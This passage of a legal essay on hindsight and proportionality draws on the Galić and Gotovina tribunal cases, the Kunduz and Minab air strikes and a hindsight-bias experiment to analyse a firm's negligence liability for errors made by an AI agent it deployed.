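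Failing the reasonableness test was not enough for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors also had to prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing the circumstances that gave rise to the expectation of excessive casualties. "Wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. An officer who knows that a square is full of people therefore can't escape conviction by saying it never occurred to him that a shell would kill them. If he carelessly failed to find out that the square was full, he has probably broken the treaty but has not committed this crime. The judgment is less clear about knowledge of civilian status. It allows conviction for attacking civilians if the perpetrator "was aware or should have been aware" that they were civilians, while the tribunal's digest mentions only awareness.

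### Two shells at a football match

The Galić judges applied proportionality to the facts only once. On 1 June 1993 residents of Dobrinja, a Sarajevo suburb, held a football tournament. They knew the danger and chose a sheltered place, the corner of a car park with six-storey blocks of flats on three sides and a hill on the fourth. Nobody on the Serb side of the front line could see it. About 200 people were watching, including women and children. During the second match, two mortar shells landed in the car park, killing more than ten people and injuring about a hundred. According to the tribunal's digest, half of the victims were soldiers of the Bosnian government army.

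The judges found no evidence that the Serb gunners knew about the tournament, so a majority considered two possibilities. If the gunners had fired into a residential area at random, without taking feasible steps to verify a target, the attack would have been unlawful. If they had known about the gathering and meant to hit the soldiers, it would still have been unlawful, because anyone would have expected excessive harm from shelling a crowd that included many children. The majority concluded that this was indiscriminate shelling of a civilian area, partly because Serb forces had often shelled the neighbourhood.

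Bartels thinks the judges had no reason to discuss proportionality here. The gunners couldn't see the car park, and their mortars couldn't distinguish soldiers from spectators, so the attack was indiscriminate however many casualties they expected. He seems right about the law. The digest makes matters worse by presenting the judges' hypothetical as a finding that the attack, when planned, "had clearly been expected" to cause excessive harm. In the judgment, that expectation depends on knowledge the gunners may not have had.

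However, the judges' reasoning avoids hindsight, because neither branch depends on how many people died. The decision to fire the two shells would have been just as unlawful if both had hit an empty corner of the car park, but Galić could not have been convicted for it, since the crime requires death or serious injury.

The trial judges sentenced Galić to twenty years. In 2006 the appeals chamber dismissed his appeal and raised the sentence to life imprisonment. Bartels reports that the chamber also affirmed the trial judges' statement of the law of proportionality, so the formula still stands.

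### Gotovina and the 200-metre circle

On 4 August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, a region that rebel Serbs had controlled as a self-proclaimed republic. Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation. On 2 August he had ordered his artillery to strike enemy front lines, command posts and communications centres, and to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". At least 20,000 Serb civilians fled the four towns.

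The trial judges found that at least 900 shells and rockets fell on Knin in a day and a half, according to the summary in the ICTY's appeal judgment (2012). Sense Centar, which documents the tribunal's work, reports 600 on 4 August and 300 the next day. At least 150 more fell on or near Benkovac, and at least 150 on or near Gračac.

Each town contained at least one target that the Croatians could lawfully attack. In Knin these included the Krajina army's headquarters, two barracks, the police station and the railway station. The prosecutors therefore had to show that the gunners had fired at each town as a whole. The wording of Gotovina's order did not settle this. An artillery expert for the prosecution said officers could read it as permitting random fire, Gotovina's own artillery chief said it meant firing at targets already on the army's lists, and a defence expert thought it could be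 read in several ways.

If a shell landed within 200 metres of a listed target, the judges accepted that the gunners had aimed at the target. They treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In Knin they found that at least 50 shells had landed between 300 and 700 metres from the nearest target. At least four had landed close to the hospital, about 450 metres from the nearest listed target.

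The accuracy of artillery depends on the gun, the distance, the wind, the air temperature and much else. The court heard three witnesses on the subject:

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error described |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery officer, for the prosecution | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 metres in range from the gun itself, and 18 to 60 metres more for each outside factor |
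| Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70 to 75 metres in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, Canadian officer who was in Knin with the UN | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Anything within 400 metres would be acceptable for a first shot |

None of them mentioned 200 metres. The Croatians had fired 130 mm guns at Knin from 25 to 27 kilometres away, much further than in Konings's example, and had also used rocket launchers, which everyone agreed were less precise.

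The judges made a separate finding about Milan Martić, the president of the rebel republic. The Croatian army reported firing twelve 130 mm shells at his apartment on two occasions on 4 August, and it fired an unknown number at another place where it thought he was. The judges accepted that he was a lawful target but found the attacks disproportionate because of the number and type of shells, the firing distance, the times of day and the surrounding homes. This was the only time the tribunal weighed the two sides of the proportionality rule in a case where the question really arose, and Bartels thinks the judges could have done it better.

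The court convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač, who commanded Croatia's special police, of taking part in a joint plan to drive Serb civilians out of the Krajina. It sentenced Gotovina to 24 years and Markač to 18. Its finding that there was a plan depended mainly on its finding that the shelling was unlawful, which in turn depended mainly on the 200-metre standard.

### The appeal and the dissents

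All five appeal judges agreed that the 200-metre standard was an error. The trial judges had not linked it to any evidence or given a reason for it. They had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had allowed for wind and similar factors, but they hadn't allowed for these themselves. They had also applied the same figure to all four towns, although the guns' distances from their targets varied by as much as eight kilometres.

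The judges split over what followed from the error. The majority held that without an established margin it could not exclude that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. It added that some shells in Knin might have been meant for moving vehicles, since one had hit a police car and Serb tanks and trucks had driven through the town. The majority found that the remaining evidence, which included an ambiguous order, incomplete artillery reports, and seven witnesses who thought the shelling indiscriminate, was not enough for proof beyond reasonable doubt. At a planning meeting on 31 July Gotovina had said that his troops could destroy Knin "in its entirety in a few hours", but the majority thought he might have been describing their capability.

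Judge Carmel Agius, in dissent, accused the majority of raising the margin of error without limit. He wrote that under the majority's reasoning it would "practically be impossible to classify any attack as indiscriminate" from evidence about impacts. The witnesses' testimony remained in evidence after the majority rejected the 200-metre margin, and none of them had put the margin above 400 metres. Army documents indicated that the gunners used a ten-digit coordinate system that could plot a target to within a metre. Agius thought a reasonable court could rely on the shells that had landed 450, 700 and 800 metres from any target without setting an exact margin of error.

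His best argument concerned the hit on the police car, which the majority used as a sign that the gunners could see and aim at moving vehicles. If so, he asked, how could they miss buildings with known coordinates by hundreds of metres? The majority might have replied that the hit was luck, but then it would not be evidence that anyone was aiming at vehicles.

Agius was less convincing when he stressed that Leslie's 400-metre margin applied only to a first shot. Gunners correct later shots when someone can see where earlier ones landed. The trial judges could not establish that the Croatians had anyone watching Knin, and Agius defended that finding. If nobody was watching, the margin for a first shot may have applied to every shot.

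Judge Fausto Pocar, who also dissented, complained that the majority had struck down one standard without supplying another, and asked whether the margin was now 400 metres, 100 metres or none. CILJ's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač* agrees with Agius that the majority should have reviewed all the evidence together, including the impact sites. This criticism seems fair, because the error in the trial judgment was a bad number, and the appeal judges could have checked whether the conclusion held for every number the witnesses had supported.

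### Reading an aim from a crater

A crater is evidence of where a shell landed, but whether the gunner did anything wrong depends on where he aimed. A court can infer his aim from the crater only if it knows how often a properly aimed shell lands that far from its target.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the margin. Suppose shells miss only by falling short or going too far, the misses follow a bell curve, and half of all shells land within 75 metres of the aiming point, which is close to the distance Rajčić gave. About 6 of 900 shells would then land more than 300 metres away. If half land within 150 metres instead, about 160 would. The trial judges found at least 50 that far away in Knin, which is far more than careful gunners would produce under the first assumption but well within what they would produce under the second. Real misses also come in groups, because one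 wrong estimate of the wind shifts a whole salvo, so 50 stray shells may result from only a few errors.

According to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, a Croatian news report, Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 of at least 1,205 projectiles had landed more than 400 metres from a target, and that the artillery was therefore 99% accurate. The appeal judges noted that the prosecution never rebutted the figure of 13. But the percentage is misleading, because the trial judges could establish where only some of the shells landed. The 13 were the known distant misses, while the 1,205 included hundreds of shells that nobody could place. The sample of located shells may also be skewed in the other direction, since UN staff and foreign monitors were more likely to record shells that fell near their own buildings.

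The tribunal had drawn a similar inference in Galić's case, from one shell rather than 900 but with better support. On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed more than 60 people at Sarajevo's Markale market. A majority of the trial judges concluded that Serb forces had fired it at the market deliberately. They had evidence that a crew could hit such a target with one shot if it had already recorded the range, and that 10 to 12 shells had landed around the market in the previous four months, mostly of the same calibre and from the same direction.

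Neither the trial judges nor the appeal judges in Gotovina's case asked whether the decision to fire was reasonable given how inaccurate the guns were. If a careful crew could miss by 500 metres, the stray shells do not show where it was aiming. But the commander would then have been firing hundreds of shells into an inhabited town knowing that many could land that far from their targets. A larger margin of error would explain more of the stray shells, but it would also make the order to fire harder to defend. The appeal judges stated in a footnote that they took no position on whether using weapons with particular margins of error would be lawful.

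Bartels thinks the trial judges could have taken this approach from the start, since the Croatian army had target lists and they could have asked what harm to expect from shelling each target. The tribunal had already reasoned this way when it convicted Martić himself in 2007 for ordering attacks with unguided cluster munitions. It held that such weapons are indiscriminate when used in cities, which a commander can know before he fires.

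### A rule that the tribunal mostly recited

Bartels searched the tribunal's case law for proportionality and found that the judges had often stated the principle but had hardly ever applied it. In the trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik, the judges stated the rule but said it did not apply because the old town contained no military targets. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, they called the devastation of a village "out of all proportion" to military necessity after finding that it held no military installation. In a case about Kosovo, they listed the casualties and destruction of a whole campaign and declared that the attacks could not have been proportionate. They judged the attacks by their results and did not estimate the military advantage.

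The tribunal's judges sometimes worded the test wrongly. In its first full case to address the principle, in 2000, they compared civilian damage with the military advantage "gained", which is known only after the attack. The Galić judges corrected this three years later.

Part of the explanation is that the tribunal's statute did not make disproportionate attacks a separate crime. They came up only as evidence that an army had attacked civilians. Criminal procedure also makes the rule harder to enforce. Although soldiers must hold fire when they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, a court must acquit a soldier who fired if it is unsure whether he could have believed the person was not a civilian. Bartels concludes that, with the Gotovina convictions overturned, the International Criminal Court has no precedent if it ever tries a case about a disproportionate attack.

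Military lawyers had criticized the Gotovina trial judgment from the opposite side. Walter Huffman, a retired American general, objected that Gotovina could not have known that a court would later hold his artillery to such a strict standard of accuracy. This is an unusual complaint about hindsight, because it concerns a standard the trial judges had invented rather than facts discovered later. Bartels partly defends the judges, pointing out that they gave Gotovina the benefit of the doubt on several questionable targets, including road junctions that shells could not destroy, and declined to judge strikes where they lacked evidence about what the army was firing at.

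The appeal ruling on Martić's apartment again confuses the two points of view. The majority did not decide whether the attack was disproportionate, but it gave little weight to the trial judges' finding that it was, because they had neither concretely assessed the military advantage nor made findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The first criticism is sound, because harm can be judged excessive only in relation to the military advantage. The second is hard to reconcile with a rule about expected harm. Agius answered that the number of shells, the type of gun and the surrounding homes were enough, and the Croatian army knew all of these when it fired.

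### Applying the formula to deployers

The Galić formula transfers fairly well to a civil case about an AI agent. For the payments firm, the test would be whether a reasonably well-informed manager in the firm's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected the agent to close too many honest customers' accounts. The test would be stricter for a firm with its own fraud analysts than for a small firm that bought the agent ready-made. Claimants wouldn't have to prove the extra mental element, since negligence is enough in a civil court.

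The requirement to make reasonable use of the available information would matter a great deal, because a firm might hold the pilot logs, the developer's published list of faults and a month of customer complaints, and still never put them together. The reasoning about the sniper at Dobrinja also helps here. If the firm had records of which customers had moved abroad, it could have seen that the agent was misjudging them. If it had no such records, it was letting the agent close accounts without a way to tell thieves from customers who had moved. But the sniper could simply have held his fire, whereas a firm that stops closing suspicious accounts leaves some customers to be robbed. A court would still have to weigh that harm against the harm of wrongful closures.

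The Gotovina appeal bears on what claimants can prove from the number of mistakes. Suppose the firm estimated a 0.5% error rate from a test on 10,000 old accounts, in which the agent made 50 mistakes. The true rate for accounts like those was very probably between about 0.4% and 0.7%, below the break-even point of 0.75%. If the agent then wrongly closes 200 accounts out of 10,000, chance can't explain the difference. Either the firm's real customers differed from those in the test or something changed after launch, and the claimants would have to show that the firm should have noticed.

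Suppose instead that the 0.5% came from a test on 400 accounts with two mistakes. The true rate could easily have been anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1.8%. The 200 wrongful closures are then much less surprising, so they are weaker evidence that something went wrong after the test. But the firm's position is worse, because it launched without knowing whether the error rate was above or below 0.75%, and it could have found out with a larger test. This is the question about inaccurate guns that the tribunal left open. A deployer that defends a bad result by saying the agent was always unpredictable is also saying that it chose to deploy an unpredictable agent.

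A court in such a case needs an error margin based on evidence, preferably from tests that the firm or the developer ran before launch. A judge who declared that any error rate above 1% proves carelessness would repeat the trial chamber's mistake. The opposite mistake is to decide, as the Gotovina majority did, that without an agreed margin the errors count for almost nothing. That might be defensible when a general faces 24 years in prison and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a customer suing over a frozen account only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the court can use a range and ask whether the firm was careless at both the lowest and highest figures the evidence supports.

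## Two air strikes on wrong information: Kunduz 2009 and Minab 2026

In the Gotovina case, the judges had to infer where the gunners were aiming, but in two later cases the weapons went where the attackers sent them and the attackers were wrong about who was there. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, and killed civilians he had mistaken for Taliban fighters. German courts denied the families damages, partly because they found that he could not have foreseen the civilians' presence. In February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school at Minab, in southern Iran, apparently because the targeting data was out of date. The US military reportedly had the right information, which the people choosing targets didn't see. No court has ruled on the Minab strike.

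### The tankers on the sandbank

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, seven kilometres from a German base commanded by Colonel Georg Klein, and the insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to drain off fuel. *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) reconstructs what Klein knew that night almost minute by minute.

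An informant tipped off the base at about 8 p.m. Shortly after midnight a surveillance aircraft found the tankers, and its video showed several vehicles and many people around them. At 12:30 a.m. the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. The aircraft then ran low on fuel. Klein's staff asked for a replacement, but the NATO-led force's headquarters would send one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, which was untrue, and two American F-15s arrived at 1:10 a.m.

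Klein's staff called the informant at least seven times, and he kept saying that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Klein also had an intelligence warning that insurgents planned to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but Klein refused. They recommended heavier bombs, but he chose the smallest available, with delayed fuses to limit the blast. The pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m.

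The Kunduz strike killed Abdul Bayan, twelve, and Nesarullah, eight, the sons of a local man named Abdul Hanan. Nobody knows how many others died. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians. The UN mission in Afghanistan put the number of dead civilians at 74. Germany's Federal Prosecutor General thought the bombs had killed or injured about 50 people, mostly Taliban. A German parliamentary inquiry found reports giving figures from 14 to 142 dead. Villagers had removed the bodies within hours, and the prosecutor considered exhumation impossible because of local religious and social customs.

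### Why the prosecutor closed the case

The prosecutor dropped the criminal inquiry in April 2010. Germany's war-crimes code punishes an attacker who is certain that he will cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected no civilian harm, which ruled out a war crime even if that belief was careless.

On ordinary murder, the prosecutor relied on the strike being lawful under the law of war, so he had to consider whether Klein's belief was reasonable as well as honest. He reasoned that an objective observer would not have expected civilians in the middle of the night, during Ramadan, in an insurgent stronghold at least 850 metres from the nearest village. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his reports fitted the video.

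Hanan's lawyers argued the opposite, that many civilians were outdoors that night because of Ramadan. A German appeal court complained that they had offered no evidence for this. Both arguments are plausible, and Hanan's seems more convincing now that we know villagers were at the river.

The video supported Klein less than the prosecutor implied. People appeared on the aircraft's infrared images as dots of heat, and the prosecutor accepted that nobody could tell Taliban fighters from civilians by their clothes. The images could confirm what the informant said about the tankers, but not what he said about the people. The seven calls added little because one man answered them all. If he was lying or couldn't see well, all seven answers would have been wrong. Klein therefore depended on a single source with a good but short record.

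The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military gain. The prosecutor's decision therefore did not depend on Klein's lack of foresight.

The parliamentary inquiry concluded from the information it had gathered that the strike was disproportionate and that Klein should not have ordered it, but it found that he had acted to the best of his knowledge. It also found that he had broken some of the NATO force's rules of engagement. The prosecutor considered these violations irrelevant because the rules protected civilians more than the law required. A deployer that broke its own safety rules could not count on the same treatment in a negligence case, since Och expects American courts to look at companies' own policies when they decide what reasonable care required.

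### Who pays when the error is excused

Hanan and another bereaved relative sued the German state for compensation. They lost in Bonn, in Cologne and finally, in October 2016, at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Most of that court's reasons had nothing to do with what Klein could have known.

It held that, under international law, the right to claim for breaches of the law of war generally belongs to states, not individuals. It also held that the German law on state liability does not cover armed conflict abroad. Beinlich (2020), in *Staatshaftung im Lichte der Grundrechte*, summarises the reasons for the second holding: the legislators who wrote the law did not have foreign wars in mind, mass claims might undermine parliament's control of the budget, and Germany might have to pay for its allies' wrongs. Hanan would have lost on either point even if Klein had been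 reckless.

The court added that even if the state-liability law did apply, Klein had broken no duty, because the presence of civilians was not objectively foreseeable to him and he had taken all feasible precautions. The court thus judged him without hindsight in a civil case, and a deployer sued for negligence would ask for a similar ruling.

In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up the families' complaint, and its reasons made the fallback finding, that Klein had broken no duty, much more important. The court doubted that the state-liability law could exclude foreign operations altogether, since fundamental rights bind German authorities abroad and the right to compensation derives from those rights. It left the point undecided because the fallback finding was enough to defeat the claim. The outcome of claims under the state-liability law therefore now depends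 on what Klein could have foreseen in the early hours of 4 September 2009.

The government did make voluntary payments of $5,000, without accepting any legal duty. The European Court of Human Rights says it paid this amount for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people. Beinlich says the government offered one payment per family, however many members it had lost, so Hanan would have been offered a single payment for his two sons. Beinlich thinks the legislature could create a different liability scheme for victims of combat. If the scheme did not require fault, Germany could excuse Klein and still compensate Hanan.

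Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, but only about the quality of Germany's investigation, so the judges did not decide whether the strike was lawful or whether Germany owed him money. In February 2021 they held unanimously that the investigation had been adequate. The prosecutor had secured radio recordings and infrared images that nobody could have tampered with, and German prosecutors had no power to investigate inside Afghanistan. However, the judges criticised Germany for letting Klein take part in interviews and visits in the two days after the strike.

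They also said that an investigation into mass casualties must normally establish how many people died and who they were. They excused the failure to do so here partly because the number of deaths did not affect Klein's criminal liability, which depended on what he thought when he gave the order. A standard that looks only at what the decision-maker knew can therefore leave the harm without a full investigation.

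Hanan could do little to fill the gap. When he tried to force a prosecution, the German appeal court rejected his motion because he had not properly discussed evidence such as the radio transcript and the video. The prosecutor had given him access only to the unclassified parts of the file.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths from military strikes, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting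 data might explain the mistake.

Most of what the public has learned since then comes from unnamed officials. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the most detail. The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the school yard.

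Two American target databases carried notices that users must update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts therefore updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not update many others. Senior commanders approved strikes on targets that had not been updated anyway, for reasons of "expediency", two sources told CNN.

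The military may also have held the correct information. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had been visible online for years, so anyone with an internet connection could have learned of it.

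The Decoder also reports that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform with Anthropic's AI model Claude built in. The system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive has said that he does not know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets in Iran. Amnesty International USA criticised this statement as shifting blame to the military.

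The strongest claim about AI comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter relaying a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, its headline goes further than its text, and the officials are anonymous. Until the Pentagon publishes the review, outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to AI.

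The official inquiry has moved slowly. CNN reported in July that investigators had given their findings to Central Command, which ran the war, in April. A US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, and the official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. Members of Congress called for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November (Newsweek, November 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). No court or published inquiry has found anyone at fault.

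### Information in the wrong part of the organisation

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Whether that is right depends on which information the attackers neglected.

The notices in the databases are the easiest to judge. A notice that a record needs checking doesn't identify the error, but it is reason enough not to rely on the record yet. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who approved the strikes knew that they were acting on unverified records. Klein had at least asked about civilians. Under the Galić formula, which requires reasonable use of the available information, ignoring the notices would be hard to defend. The commanders could reply that delay would have endangered American forces, which is a good reason to hurry an attack on a missile launcher that may drive away, but a much weaker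 one for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

The analyst's note from 2019 is a harder case. An officer who could not see the note effectively did not have it, and a criminal court trying that officer would probably find the same. But the law of war also binds the state, which did have the note. International lawyers broadly agree that a state must choose targets in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. The question is then whether a reasonable military would have connected the analysts' tool to the target database.

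Hindsight makes this question look simpler than it was. Anyone who knows the school was bombed knows which note to look for, but before the war it was presumably one of a great many notes, most of them about sites that nobody ever attacked. A fair court would ask what linking the two systems would have cost and how many wrong targets the link was likely to catch. It might still fault the military, but for keeping its records apart rather than for missing this particular note.

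The payments firm could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a customer tells the support desk that she has moved to Portugal. The desk records this, but the agent reads only the address table, sees a login from Lisbon and closes her account. Her claim is against the firm, which had both records, so the firm would gain little by arguing that the agent saw only one. The court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have given the agent access to the support notes before letting it close accounts.

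Warnings about stale data also change the arithmetic of the Hand formula. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 accounts carry a notice that nobody has confirmed the address for five years, and the firm's tests before launch showed that the agent gets 4% of such accounts wrong. The firm should then expect 32 mistakes among the 800. If it expects 18 more among the other 9,200, the overall error rate is still 0.5%, and the firm is still right not to spend $30,000 checking every account to avoid $20,000 of harm. But checking only the 800 costs $2,400 and avoids $12,800 of harm. A deployer can therefore be careless in not checking records it has marked as doubtful, even if its average error rate is respectable.

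### Trusting a source, human or machine

Klein's defence was that he had relied on a source he had good reason to trust. A deployer that relies on an AI system will say the same, and the weaknesses in Klein's position suggest that it would need a record of the system's performance on similar cases and a check that uses information the system didn't have. Looking at the support notes or ringing the customer would be such a check, whereas running the agent again on the same old address table would rely on the same information, like telephoning the informant again.

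The figure of 1,000 targets in a day doesn't prove that nobody could have checked the output at Minab. One reviewer working round the clock would have had 86 seconds per target, but fifty would have had 72 minutes per target, and the military may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. A court would need to know how many people checked, for how long, and whether they looked at anything beyond what the software showed them.

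Even target-ranking software that works well will recommend a school if the database lists the school as a naval facility. Palantir could therefore be right that its product was not at fault, and the military could still have been careless to act on the output. Likewise, if a developer builds a sound agent and the payments firm deploying it feeds it bad data, the fault is likely to be the firm's.

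Before the Iran war, Chris Jenks, an American law professor, considered a very similar case in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*. He imagines a piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post, and asks whether the mistake could be reasonable for a human but unreasonable for an AI system. He suspects that people tolerate uncertainty in war when humans decide but not when machines do, though he isn't sure why.

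One answer is that reasonableness depends on the commander's grounds for trusting each, which may have been better for the pilot than for the machine, or the reverse. If the grounds were equally good, it is hard to see why the verdicts should differ. Jenks adds that if the commander knows about both mistakes and sends both aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings, what matters is whether the commander knew or should have known this would happen. The payments firm is in the same position once the complaints begin to arrive.

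### Responsibility at the point of purchase

By the time an AI system reaches a commander, other people have already decided how much risk of error to accept. Jenks points out that the commander may have had no part in that decision and may not share the assumptions behind it. He reports Geoff Corn's proposal for "procurement or acquisition accountability", under which the people who tested a weapon should be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that it might mistake a school for a command post, and could have limited that risk but did not. If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, nobody is criminally liable, and Jenks says people who dislike that result need to start discussing why.

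Other scholars would ask more of states that use AI. One proposal covers systems that can start hostilities by themselves. Before using such a system, states would demand very high confidence in its performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against a rival system. The legal scholars Yaël Ronen and Rebecca Crootof would go further and hold states responsible for serious violations even when they were not careless. States have not adopted that approach.

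In a civil case, Corn's idea mainly helps claimants decide which documents to ask for. The payments firm is liable whichever of its employees was careless, so nobody has to decide whether the manager who bought the agent or the one who ran it was at fault. But the purchasing file may show that someone asked whether the agent could read the support notes, was told that it could not, and signed anyway. A claimant who asks only for records from the day of the closure would miss this.

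If the file shows nothing of the kind, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, the firm should win under a no-hindsight standard. Its customers would then, like Hanan, depend on whatever the firm chose to offer them, unless a contract, a statute or a rule of strict liability required it to pay.

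## The flooded bakery experiment, and tests on judges

A no-hindsight standard protects a careful deployer only if the people applying it can ignore the outcome. Experimenters can test this, but a court can't test itself because it never tries the same case both with and without the accident. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played one group of students a trial about a flooded bakery and another group a planning meeting held before the flood.

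### A drawbridge with nobody to raise it

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates took part, for $5 or course credit. Each listened to a half-hour tape, voiced by actors and accompanied by slides, about a drawbridge the city of Duluth had built across the mouth of a river. In summer and autumn, operators worked round the clock to raise it for boats. In winter the river usually froze and the boats stopped. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator in winter too, in case ice or debris caught under the bridge and dammed the water.

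Twenty-five of the students heard a planning committee debate that choice, and the other 51 heard a trial set after the city had decided against a winter operator. In the trial version, the river thawed early in March of the first winter, a barge broke loose upstream and lodged under the bridge with the ice, and the trapped water flooded a bakery, whose owner sued. The same actors played the same six witnesses in both versions and gave almost word-for-word the same evidence.

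The instructions used the Hand formula and left the students to estimate only the yearly chance of a preventable flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if that chance was above 10%. The judge on the tape told the trial groups to estimate it from the information available when the city made its decision, which is the rule the Court of Appeal applied in *Roe v Minister of Health*.

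About half of the trial students also heard a warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come and consider the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter.

| Group | Decision against the city's choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 would hire the operator | 24% |
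| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 found the city liable | 57.7% |
| Trial after the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 found the city liable | 56.0% |

Three quarters of the people who looked at the decision in advance made the same choice as the city, but most of those who looked back on it called that choice careless. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The warning made almost no difference.

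### What the testimony supported

The testimony allows a rough check on which group was more accurate. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels 14 times in the past 60 years, in five different years. Five years in 60 is 8.3%. If all five years had brought a flood, the expected loss would have been about $83,000 a year, less than the operator's salary.

The river had never reached the height of the new bridge, so a flood required something to get stuck as well as high water. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. His retired predecessor remembered four or five in 40 years, though he couldn't recall any particular one. If a flood required a loose boat, and boats broke loose independently of high water, the two would coincide in fewer than one year in a hundred, for an expected loss of about $9,000. The city was right not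 to hire on either figure.

This sum leaves out several things, most of which count against the city:

- Ice or debris could block the bridge without a boat, and boats are more likely to break loose when the river is running high, so $9,000 is too low.
- The 60 years of records describe a river with no bridge across it. Nobody could say from experience how easily this one would jam.
- Sixty years is a short record for a rare event. Five bad years could easily come from a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 18%.
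- The sum counts years and not occasions. If each of the 14 high waters could have caused its own $1,000,000 flood, the operator would have been worth hiring as long as more than 43% of them did.

The six students who would have hired the operator therefore had a case. But everyone heard the same evidence, with the same gaps in it, so only the flood can explain why the two groups disagreed. The judge on the tape had told the students to consider only what the city could have known, which ruled out counting a flood in the bridge's first winter as a sign that the risk was high all along. Without that instruction, the inference might seem fair, and Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions.

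A modest change in the estimates was enough to reverse the majority. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report imply that the planning group put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9% and the trial groups at about 13%. That four-point rise, which would matter little in most settings, crossed the 10% line. A juror's hindsight poses the same risk to any defendant whose precautions were close to the break-even point, but matters less for one who was plainly careful or plainly careless.

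### Limits of the experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski list most of the weaknesses themselves. Their participants were undergraduates, who do not resemble a typical jury, and each decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together. Nobody knew at the time whether deliberation reduced or increased hindsight bias. The trial groups also received no instruction about the burden of proof, which normally favours the defendant. A planning meeting and a trial may also be different tasks, since a trial invites people to assign blame.

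Some of these points matter less than they seem to. An earlier experiment on illegal police searches found that outcomes swayed students and adults called for jury service in much the same way. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so lawyers and clients in effect decide them by individually estimating what a court would do. The students also do not seem to have been hostile to the city. The trial group that heard no warning rated the city's lawyer higher than the planning group rated the committee member who made the same arguments, and then mostly ruled against the city.

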